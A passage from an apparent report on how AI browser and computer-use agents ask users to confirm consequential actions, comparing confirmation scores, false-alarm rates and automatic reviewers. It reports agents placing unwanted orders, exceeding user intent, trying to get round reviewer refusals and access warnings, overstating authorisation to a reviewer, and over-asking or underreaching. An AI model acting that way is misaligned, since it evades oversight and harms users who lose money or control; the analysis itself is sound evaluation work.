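Training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37% to 80%, and its recall of HIGH actions from 20% to 76%. The trained model caught 90% of HIGH actions on new websites in fields it had trained on, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which its training data excluded.

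The errors often came from taking labels at face value. Models rated a "Checkout" button HIGH although it did not necessarily submit an order. They also rated intermediate steps in a US passport application HIGH, even though only the final "Submit" had a serious effect. An agent using such a model would ask for approval too early, and the user might have to approve the same order twice.

In the earlier test by Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 did best, matching people's three-level impact ratings 58.4% of the time. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%. GPT-4 rated clearing an already empty calculator history as a significant action.

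Newer tests mostly measure whether models can recognise actions that exceed what the user authorised, which is closer to the definition of overreach than a general risk label. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) had models classify 324 actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 79.9% of the time, but on the 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard, the four models tested were right only 43% to 57% of the time. In one such task, the user wanted to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also held other history that the agent should have kept.

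The same Gemini judge then supervised an agent through 45 of these tasks. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, and the judge stopped one run that would otherwise have succeeded. A good score on single actions is therefore weak evidence that a judge will make whole tasks safer.

Better labels may improve these predictions. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for phone agents, comes with a dataset in which annotators judge each step using only what is visible at that moment. This avoids hindsight, but an annotator who guesses wrong about an ambiguous button will produce a wrong label. For *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) instead built 32 test apps that record what every action changes. They did not penalise their model for rating a button like "Send" unsafe, because a small model can't determine whether the button sends a message in a given app or only opens a confirmation.

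Their benchmark pairs each of 210 unsafe runs with a harmless one in which the user has authorised the same operations.

| Judge | Violations caught | Harmless runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.2% | 8.1% |
| MobileGrail, based on Qwen3.5-2B | 76.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B without this training | 64.5% | 75.7% |

The large models had detailed rules and examples for each app, which would not exist for most websites. Many of the violations came from simulated attacks, so the figures may not apply to ordinary mistakes. MobileGrail's main advantage is privacy, since a version of it runs on a phone and screen contents don't have to leave the device. That version typically takes 4.7 seconds per check, which would add about a minute and a half to a 20-click task.

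The tests also confirm that the current screen is not enough to judge an action. In 35 pairs of runs, the agent took the same action once with authorisation and once without. A version of the small model with a running record of what the user had authorised judged both runs correctly in 22 pairs. Without that record, the model judged both correctly in only seven.

### Predicting the next page

A click's effect often appears on the next page, so some systems try to predict that page before the agent clicks. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model receives the current page's structure, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps and safety rules. The model predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then lists any rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent has to propose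 another action.

Predicting an action's consequences can catch harm that wouldn't be visible on the next page. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent changes a computer's main Python installation to get a single project running. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks of prompt injection and agent misbehaviour, but those scores don't measure how often the model would correctly predict the result of clicking "Continue" at an unfamiliar shop.

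*PrecogUI* (2026) predicts only the types and positions of the elements on the next screen, so it can misjudge confirmation dialogs, which change the layout very little. Such a dialog may be the agent's last chance to stop.

The safeguard by Yang and colleagues, which corrected preselected options, predicts what an action would commit the user to, rather than how the page would look. Its instructions tell the model to consider commitments that arise from leaving an option selected, failing to opt out, or clicking a button such as "Accept" or "Checkout". The model records the predicted effect separately from whether the user authorised it, and must quote the user as evidence of authorisation.

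No model can reliably infer a fact that is stored only on the website, such as whether one-click ordering is switched on for this account. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, recommend small exploratory actions before consequential ones. Here the agent could open the account's payment settings before it clicks "Buy now".

A correct prediction may not stop the agent. Zhou and colleagues ran 11 models on 600 scenarios like the spa booking. The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models made the harmful booking in 71% to 92% of runs without extended reasoning, and in 18% to 52% with it. These models usually flagged the danger when asked directly about the same pages. In more than 80% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the conflict appeared in its reasoning before it clicked "Confirm". This supports using a separate check for consequential clicks, as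 some products do with an automatic reviewer.

Claude and GPT models made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but some of that safety came from underreach. Three of the five configurations completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort completed 84%.

### Trying the action in a copy

An agent can also try an action in a copy of the user's computer to see what happens. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies a running desktop, including its open programs, files and browser sessions. The copy shares the original's memory until one of them changes something, so the system doesn't have to duplicate everything at the start. An agent can try several approaches in separate copies, discard the failures and apply a successful one to the user's desktop. In the paper's tests, tasks finished up to 1.9 times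 as fast as with conventional virtual-machine copies.

This works well for an action such as reorganising files, since all the effects stay inside the copy. But a copied browser is still signed in to the real shop, so clicking "Place order" places a real order, and three copies could place three orders. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that messages and submitted forms pose the same problem, and propose restricting outside effects and requiring approval for sensitive changes.

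*CASEL* (2026), a method for choosing precautions, allows trial runs only for reversible changes or services that offer a dry run, and never for irreversible commitments. Trial runs are therefore least useful for purchases and messages, unless the shop or mail service provides a test mode.

### False alarms when few clicks matter

If consequential clicks are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier will lead an agent to ask for mostly unnecessary confirmations. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks, of which 20 are consequential, and asks the user to confirm each click the classifier flags. A classifier with 95% recall flags 19 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, the user receives 68 requests, of which 49 (72%) are unnecessary, and one consequential click goes through without confirmation.

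The result depends heavily on how common consequential clicks are and on the false-alarm rate. Recall is 95% in every row below.

| Consequential clicks per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 50 | 9% |
| 20 | 5% | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 1% | 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1 | 95% |
| 220 | 5% | 39 | 84% |

The last row resembles Zheng and colleagues' dataset, in which about 22% of actions were HIGH because annotators sought out clicks that changed something. A classifier can therefore seem much less annoying on a test set than in ordinary use.

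The rate of consequential clicks in ordinary use is probably closer to the upper rows. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues had annotators rate samples from two existing collections of phone tasks. Only 7.8% of the tasks in one and 1.9% in the other had at least a moderate impact. Each task involved several actions, so the rate per click would be even lower. But most of the tasks were browsing and searching, and someone who uses an agent mainly for shopping would see more consequential clicks.

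Raising recall to 100% in the original example would catch one more click but leave all 49 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would remove 39 of them. A fixed list could help by exempting clicks that are almost certainly harmless. If it exempted 800 of the 980 harmless clicks and false alarms were spread evenly, nine false alarms would remain, and 68% of requests would be needed. The real gain would be smaller, because classifiers are more likely to misjudge a "Checkout" button than a scroll.

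Some recent judges appear to raise fewer false alarms than the 5% per click assumed in the example. At that rate, a classifier would interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-click tasks if its errors were independent. In the test by Zhang, Li and Chen, Gemini 3.8 Flash interrupted 7.6% of harmless runs, which would be under 1% per click if those runs also had ten clicks. But it was set to flag unauthorised actions and could let an authorised purchase through without asking. An agent that must confirm every purchase would stop more often.

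## How Operator and its successors ask for confirmation

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI sorted the agent's possible actions by type because it couldn't judge in advance what every button on the web would do. It graded both the goals a user might set and the steps Operator might take to reach them by how much they could harm the user or others, and how hard the result would be to reverse. In OpenAI's example, buying a user the wrong pair of shoes would be a nuisance, but serious enough to require a safeguard before the purchase.

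The grades led to different treatment:

| What Operator did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Carried on without asking | Searching for shoes, opening the checkout page |
| Asked for confirmation | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| Paused unless the user was present | Any work on certain sites, such as email services |
| Refused | Buying or selling stocks, banking transactions |

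For passwords and card numbers, Operator used takeover instead.

Grading actions by type is easy to explain but coarse. Operator had to ask once about a $4 carton of milk and once about a $4,000 sofa, because both are purchases.

### What the user sees

OpenAI published two sample confirmations. In one, a user asked Operator to send an email requesting a password reset. Operator wrote the email, then named the recipient and asked, "Would you like me to send it?" In the other, a user wanted to delete every email labeled "GitHub Notifications." Operator selected the emails, said it was about to delete them and asked whether to proceed.

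Both users had already requested the action, but the questions are still useful because they let the user check details, such as the address on the email or the list of selected messages.

However, Operator's message gives only the model's own account of what it is about to do. If Operator had selected the wrong 200 emails, it might still have reported selecting the GitHub notifications. The user would have to look at the browser to find the mistake, and the sample message didn't give the number of emails.

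### Watch mode

OpenAI added watch mode for sites where a mistake could do more damage. It paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after returning. OpenAI's main example was email, where Operator might accidentally share private information.

ChatGPT agent kept watch mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the mode came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI said it might reconsider this as it learned from real use.

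Unlike confirmations, watch mode depends on the site, so it can still help when the model fails to recognise that a click is serious. If Operator is about to email the wrong Daniel without asking, a user who is watching has a chance to stop it.

That chance may last only a second or two, though, and watch mode can't detect whether a user with the page open is paying attention. Watch mode also does nothing on sites OpenAI considers ordinary, such as Instacart, where Operator bought Fowler's eggs.

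### Thirteen errors in 100 tasks

OpenAI first tested Operator's model without any safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, including purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that would have caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe.

| Serious error | What a confirmation would need to show |
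|---|---|
| An email sent to the wrong recipient | The full address |
| Email labels wrongly removed in bulk | Which emails, and how many |
| The same error with labels in another task | Which emails, and how many |
| A medication reminder set for the wrong date | The date |
| The wrong item ordered for food delivery | The item |

These rates are rough because they come from only 100 prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 21% for all errors and from about 2% to 11% for the serious ones. OpenAI also chose the prompts before the public had used Operator, so they may not match what people later asked it to do.

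OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. It published no calculation, and the estimate looks optimistic. In a separate test, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about to prevent 90% of all mistakes (0.92 × 0.98 = 0.90). If they caught 70%, the reduction would be about 64%, leaving nearly two serious mistakes per 100 tasks instead of 0.5.

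Users probably catch fewer than 98% of mistakes. People supervising Operator in Tang and colleagues' study overlooked a lot, although the study did not test confirmation requests. A user can easily spot the wrong dish in a one-line food order, but has to remember the right date to notice that a medication reminder is a day late.

### Confirmation scores from 2025 to 2026

Operator's confirmation recall averaged 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. If each task required one confirmation, Operator failed to ask in about 49 of them. The average could also hide very weak categories, since eighteen categories at 100% and two at 20% would also average 92%.

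Operator bought eggs for Fowler about two weeks after OpenAI published this score. The purchase is consistent with that score, since an agent with 92% recall skips 8 of every 100 confirmations it should request.

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a version of its o3 model with extra training on when to confirm and when to refuse. OpenAI reran the confirmation test and reported 94%, two points higher than before. That gain amounts to about 12 of the 607 tasks and could be due to chance. The new version also asked before every financial transaction in the test set, which was a more useful improvement for shoppers than the overall gain.

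Two months later, OpenAI reported 91.0% recall for ChatGPT agent. The same table listed 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version, both lower than OpenAI had announced earlier. OpenAI did not explain why, but it may have changed the test, the grading or the versions of the models. In that table, ChatGPT agent's recall was 1.1 points below the o3 version's. Comparing it with the 94% announced in May would overstate the gap as three points.

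OpenAI also said the 91.0% was an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were "false negatives", apparently meaning that the agent had properly asked for confirmation but the test marked it as failing. If half the failures were false negatives, the true figure would be 95.5%.

ChatGPT agent did better on actions that OpenAI considered critical. It asked for confirmation before 100.0% of financial transactions and permission changes (such as sharing a document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI didn't give the number of trials, but if 99.9% is a simple share, there was at least one failure in at least 667 trials, which may have been repeated runs of a smaller set of tasks.

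OpenAI then replaced the test, so the later results aren't comparable with those from 2025. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced what the company called an improved version and also reported scores on it for two older models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeat those models' scores unchanged, so the later results are probably comparable with one another.

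| Published | Model | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, original | 92% | – | – |
| May 2025 | Operator, o3 version | 94% | 100% | – |
| July 2025 | Operator, original (restated) | 90.8% | – | – |
| July 2025 | Operator, o3 version (restated) | 92.1% | – | – |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| March 2026, new test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
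| March 2026, new test | GPT-5.3 Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| March 2026, new test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| April 2026, new test | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| July 2026, new test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| July 2026, new test | GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| July 2026, new test | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 100% | 99% |

The financial score fell from 100% for GPT-5.5 to 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which deserves more attention than the one-point changes in the general score. After rounding, 100% means the model missed fewer than 1 in 200 confirmations, and 98% means it missed about 1 in 50. Without the number of cases, however, readers can't tell whether the decline is real, because a single miss in 50 transactions would give a score of 98%.

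For its next generation of models, OpenAI also tested whether the confirmation policy prevented harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the rates of unintended outcomes in simulated workplaces with and without the policy. The policy reduced the overall rate for all four models tested.

### From trained behaviour to a written policy

Until GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its computer-use models. According to the blogger's copy, Operator's instructions also contained a short version of the rules. To make agents start asking reliably before joining a waiting list, for example, OpenAI would probably have had to retrain the model.

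OpenAI instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow the confirmation policy it is given. OpenAI writes a policy and places it in the system prompt, but a developer building on the model can supply a different one. OpenAI's rules on high-risk actions still apply and are supposed to take precedence if they conflict with the developer's policy.

This lets OpenAI correct a bad rule by editing text. It did so while testing dots, its always-on agents. Dots have a custom policy because they often work without a fresh request from the user. OpenAI reports that testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for approval. The company rewrote the policy and retested some of the scenarios. The changes fixed the problems in those scenarios, even when a user had told the dot never to ask permission.

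OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends three levels of control:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user must take over | The last step of changing a password, getting past a browser's security warning |
| Ask every time, just before acting | Paying, sending a message, deleting data, subscribing to notifications |
| Ask unless the user's request already allowed it | Logging in to a site the user named, accepting a browser permission prompt, uploading a file |

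The guide includes sample text for developers to adapt. One rule is "Do not ask early", and under another, the agent should finish as much of the task as possible before asking. The agent may combine several imminent actions in one question if they are well defined, but it may not ask for approval of vague future steps.

Suppose a developer uses this policy in a shopping agent, and a user who has already given the agent their office address types, "Order two packs of size 4 coffee filters and use my office address for delivery." The agent can search, choose a product and fill the basket without asking. Under the guide, typing personal data into a form counts as sharing it, but the user has approved this use, so the agent can enter the address too. It then stops at "Place order" and explains what it is about to buy. If the user had not mentioned delivery to the office, the agent would also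 have had to ask before typing the address.

The levels also determine how the agent should handle some of the smaller agreements on the coach-booking site. Ticking a marketing box would presumably count as subscribing to notifications, so the agent would have to ask first. It could accept the location prompt without asking only if the user had already allowed it. The guide doesn't cover boxes that the site has ticked in advance.

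Developers can make the policy stricter or looser. A company might require approval for every email that leaves its network but let its agent rename files without asking. OpenAI said when it introduced the system that it could eventually let individual users customise the policy. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra, business customers could control when a person must confirm a consequential action, according to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*.

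The main risk of a written policy is that other instructions can conflict with it. *Using GPT-6*, another OpenAI guide for developers, offers a prompt for models that ask too often, telling them not to seek permission for anything "strongly implied from the task instruction". This is reasonable for a programming agent that keeps stopping before harmless edits, but a shopping agent might treat a search request like Fowler's as strongly implying an order. OpenAI's rule on payments should still make the agent ask, but only if the model gives that rule priority over the prompt.

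Developers don't have to rely entirely on the model's reading of the policy. In a later version of the computer-use guide, OpenAI tells them that the code carrying out the model's actions must "apply your permission rules". That code could block all clicks on a payment page until the user has approved the order. It would still have to recognise the payment page, which is difficult on unfamiliar sites but much easier for a company whose agent uses only three suppliers.

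### The missing false-alarm rate

All the scores in the table come from OpenAI's own tests of its rules. OpenAI also trained the models on the same rules, so they may do worse on websites and requests unlike those in the training and test sets. Outside researchers can't check this from the published averages.

The scores also measure only recall, and OpenAI's tables of confirmation scores don't include false alarms. Two agents could both score 94% even if one asked a needless question every week and the other asked one every minute.

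OpenAI published how often the o3 version of Operator refused harmless requests, but that only measures whether the agent accepts a task. The closest measure to a false-alarm rate for confirmation requests is in the GPT-5.4 report. OpenAI took conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and automatically labelled the results for several kinds of behaviour, including "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". It classed this as a form of deception and charted it with the others. The measure can help detect a new model that asks far more often, but it doesn't show how often an agent stops unnecessarily during a browser task.

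Some evidence suggests that false alarms are a practical problem. *Using GPT-6* has an entry called "Unnecessary approval pauses" for developers whose model keeps asking before it proceeds. OpenAI says there that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. Many of those questions may be worthwhile, since an agent that guesses what to do about a sold-out product can choose a bad substitute.

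In the OpenAI forum post *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a developer described an older computer-use model that indicated it was confirming an action with the user when the only action it had proposed was taking a screenshot, which changes nothing. The model may have been rechecking the page before asking about something else, but the developer's program had no way to send an approval, so the task stalled. A recall score would not have captured this problem.

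### What a flat score means

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, the general score stayed at 93% or 94%, except for GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 91%. This suggests that the newer models still skip about 6 or 7 of every 100 confirmations they should request. If an agent with 94% recall took 20 consequential actions in a week, and its misses were independent, it would have a 71% chance of taking at least one without asking. This would usually do no harm, because the user wanted the action anyway.

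Despite the flat score, these models may cause different amounts of harm. Suppose a model takes 1,000 consequential actions, 50 of them mistaken, and skips 6% of confirmations. If it skips them as often for mistaken actions as for correct ones, about three mistakes go through unconfirmed. A later model with the same recall but only ten mistakes per 1,000 actions would let through fewer than one. If people then gave that model ten times as much work, it would let through about six.

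The model may also have improved in ways that the test can't detect. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that a large fraction of recorded failures were errors in the test, and it hasn't said how many of these errors remain in the new version. If test designers and careful users disagree about 5% of the cases, even a very good model would stay near 95%. Such a ceiling could explain why several models have almost the same score, but so could a real weakness that training has not fixed, such as failing to recognise an unusual button. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing whether the same cases fail each time.

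Steady recall also does not show that a model keeps to its instructions in other settings. In the same report that gave GPT-5.6 its 93% to 94%, OpenAI disclosed that in separate programming tests, the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. The absolute rates were low, and programming is different work from shopping. But the two models' general confirmation scores were almost the same, so they did not reflect this difference.

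## Replacing the user's approval with an automatic check

A confirmation protects the user only if the agent asks and the user reads the question. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic moved some approvals from the user to an automatic reviewer, a separate model that allows a proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Both companies began with programming agents, which can ask for permission dozens of times in a session.

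The best evidence for the change comes from programming too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 97% of permission requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time if they had already answered 50 or more requests. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

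The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone about to spend their own money. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands its reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's reason for using a separate model to review actions in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. In their illustration from OpenAI's internal use of its programming agent, Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

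The same reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour, such as sending data somewhere the user had not intended.

### Claude in Chrome's three modes

Anthropic added a reviewer to Claude in Chrome when it released the extension to all paying customers in August 2026. Users choose between three modes.

When the newer side panel prompts the user about an action in manual mode, the user can allow it once, deny it, or allow everything on that website. A user who allows everything on a shop's website will see few further prompts there, although Claude still asks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file.

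In the older panel, the user approves a plan that lists the websites Claude will use and describes its approach. The user can request changes before approving it, and Claude must ask before departing from the plan or taking a sensitive action.

If the reviewer blocks an action in automatic mode, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks (in Claude Code, three in a row or 20 in a session), it returns to asking at every step. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic mode, already the default in the newer panel, would become the default in most of its apps.

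The third mode, "Skip all approvals", turns off both the reviewer and the questions. Anthropic recommends it only for tasks in which the user completely trusts every app and file involved.

### What the reviewer compares

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the reviewer checks actions, such as opening a new website or typing into a page, against the user's original request and blocks any that don't match.

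In the earlier example, the user asked Claude to "Draft a reply to Dana saying Saturday works for me." If Claude writes the reply and then tries to click "Send", the reviewer should block the click, because the user asked only for a draft. A check that blocks only dangerous actions could let the click pass, because it looks harmless by itself.

The automatic reviewer needs to know what a click would land on, such as a "Send" button. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that the automatic check can use the latest screenshot. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, reports that Anthropic originally removed Claude's own text and tool results from the input to Claude Code's reviewer, so that text planted in a file or web page could not influence it directly. Including a screenshot gives up some of that protection, but it can reveal a wrong recipient or a ticked insurance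 box.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that vetoes actions by Google's Chrome agent that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered web content, which makes it hard for a malicious page to attack. But if the description amounts to "click Continue", the critic can't detect that the page has added insurance to the order.

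According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide, the Codex reviewer receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool results and the exact action proposed, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer runs only when an action needs approval. In the May 2026 version of the guide, opening a new website in the browser triggered a review, but requests to control a desktop app still went to the user. A reviewer that checks only whether the agent may visit a shop would not catch an unwanted order placed there.

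### Whether Claude in Chrome can buy anything

During the 2025 pilot, Claude in Chrome asked the user before making a purchase. The guide Anthropic published in June 2026 already included the current ban on purchases. In June, Claude was still allowed to permanently delete emails and files with explicit permission, but by August that was banned too.

The company's safety page from November is less clear. Its shorter list of prohibited actions leaves out purchases, and Anthropic holds users responsible there for any purchases Claude makes. Neither point cancels the ban, since an agent can break a rule and someone then has to pay. Claude in Chrome is probably still not supposed to buy anything, even when the user asks it to. Anthropic's help pages do not explain whether software outside the model enforces this, so a purchase may still be technically possible.

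The rules on messages are looser. Sending an email is neither prohibited nor among the actions that always need explicit permission, so in automatic mode Claude can send one if the reviewer judges it safe and in line with the request. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or consider manual mode, when work involves money or "messages sent as you". In this product, the reviewer therefore matters more for preventing unwanted emails, posts and free bookings than for preventing unwanted purchases.

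### Google's confirmation flag

Google's computer-use tool for developers uses an automatic check to decide when to ask a person. According to Google's developer guide, when the model proposes a click, an internal safety system can allow it, block it or mark it "require_confirmation". The guide's example of a marked action is a click on a checkbox.

The developer's program must then show the request to the user. If the user approves, the program carries out the click and reports the approval to the model. If the user declines, the program must not carry out the click, according to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*.

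The check covers payments, messages, new accounts, legal terms and cookie banners, among other things. Developers can switch off selected categories, though the model may still prompt for confirmation.

This design leaves the decision to the user but relies on the developer to ask for it. Google's sample code prints why confirmation is needed and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The code is only a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would approve every flagged purchase automatically.

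Google's own browser agent also has users review a plan before it starts, and it may ask them to take over to complete a payment or accept terms of service. It aims to ask for confirmation before sending messages, submitting forms or scheduling events. But Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission.

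In ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, users can let an automatic check decide which sites the agent may open, but consequential actions still need separate confirmation, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. So in these shopping products, the automatic check has mostly replaced the questions the agent asks along the way, but the agent still asks the user about the final purchase.

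### OpenAI's tests with and without review

OpenAI published the clearest before-and-after figures for such a check when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its reviewer, Auto-Review, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8% on the computer-use test described earlier.

The system card describes a closely related test in more detail. OpenAI compared models with and without its written confirmation policy, rather than with and without Auto-Review. It placed the models in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but all could be completed safely.

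| Test and safeguard | Sol without | Sol with | Astra without | Astra with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use misbehaviour, Auto-Review | 22.0% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Any unintended workplace outcome, confirmation policy | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, confirmation policy | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised outside messages, confirmation policy | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

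Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions is higher than its overall rate, so OpenAI must have calculated it from a subset of tasks, presumably those in which the agent could spend money. These tasks were also deliberately difficult, so the 38.0% figure can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary shopping.

The choice of model mattered more than the reviewer. Astra misbehaved less often without Auto-Review than Sol did with it. Auto-Review removed about 80% of Sol's failures but only 25% of Astra's. Astra's reduction could be due to chance, since it would mean 18 failures instead of 24 in 1,000 tasks, and OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks.

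The results also leave out how many tasks went unfinished because of the reviewer. If it stopped some tasks that would have ended well, part of the safety gain came from underreach. Trębacz and colleagues' 99.1% approval rate suggests few such stops, but that figure comes from programming at OpenAI, where most requests were probably routine.

A block also helps only if the agent obeys it. In another test, OpenAI started each run just after Auto-Review had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always with a very similar action. Astra never did. Both models more often looked for a way past warnings from the software they were using, such as an "access denied" message. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, though the stakes in these tasks were mostly low.

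### What Anthropic's release figures measure

For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic instead measured how often prompt injections supplied by professional security testers succeeded. It reports that, without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5. With the reviewer and a scanner for suspicious web content, it reports that none succeeded against Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

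These are good results against attackers, but they don't measure how often an agent makes purchases or sends messages that the user didn't request. Nobody had planted instructions on the Instacart page where Operator bought Fowler's eggs. An agent could resist every attack in Anthropic's test and still send Dana a message that the user wanted to keep as a draft. A reviewer that compares actions with requests might well catch this, but the release figures don't show how often it would.

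Anthropic looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt. This resembles an unwanted post from a user's account, although it happened in a programming tool.

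OpenAI's benchmark recorded misbehaviour rates of 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. The models ran in a generic test program, so these results don't show how well Claude in Chrome works with its own reviewer.

### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the agent misreads "Place order" as a link that shows the final price, a reviewer with the same screenshot and similar training may make the same error. The smaller effect of Auto-Review on Astra fits this explanation. A better agent avoids the obvious mistakes that a reviewer would catch, and the mistakes that remain are more likely to look reasonable to both models.

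The reviewer may also be a weaker model than the agent it checks. In April, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting as the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and what users wanted.

The agent can also mislead the reviewer, for example by overstating what the user authorised, as Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally did. A reviewer that reads the agent's account of the task could accept the exaggeration, which is a reason to give the reviewer the user's own words.

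Asking a person to check the actions an automatic reviewer allows might not help much. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People may do better with purchases, because they know what they wanted and can recognise the wrong item or a surprising price.

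### Requests that give the reviewer little to compare

Even a reviewer that reads the page perfectly has to work from what the user wrote.

| Request | Proposed action | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Draft a reply to Dana saying Saturday works" | Send the reply | Block it |
| "Tell Dana that Saturday works" | Send that message to Dana alone | Allow it |
| "Deal with my inbox" | Send Dana a message accepting Saturday | Refer it to the user |

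The last request arguably covers any email, including one that turns down a job. A lenient reviewer would let almost everything through, while a strict one would ask about each message and bring back the interruptions it was supposed to remove. OpenAI's reviewer has to make this choice. It can approve even a high-risk action if it finds that the user has given enough authorisation, according to OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex.

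Anthropic advises users to write specific prompts. Plan approval can also help by making a vague request more specific. If the user has approved a plan to "draft replies to the three unread emails and leave them unsent", a reviewer that can see the plan can clearly tell that any attempt to send one violates it. People also seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests, though plans may contain more to disagree with.

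Claude in Chrome's newer panel does not produce a plan for the user to approve. Claude may ask a question or two before starting work. If the user types only "Deal with my inbox", the reviewer may therefore have very little to check an email against.

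## What confirmations cost, and how users describe the failures

When an automatic reviewer can't tell whether the instruction "Deal with my inbox" covers an email, it has to interrupt the user or let the agent guess. Interrupting is worthwhile only if the question is likely to prevent enough harm to justify the time and effort the user spends answering it.

### When a question pays for itself

A simple rule is that the agent should ask if

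*p × L × d > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, *L* is what the user would lose if it went ahead, *d* is the chance that the user would notice the problem when asked, and *c* is the burden of the interruption. The left side is the loss the question prevents on average.

Suppose 4% of an agent's orders are unwanted, the user would notice half of those, and answering a confirmation takes a minute, which the user values at 30 cents.

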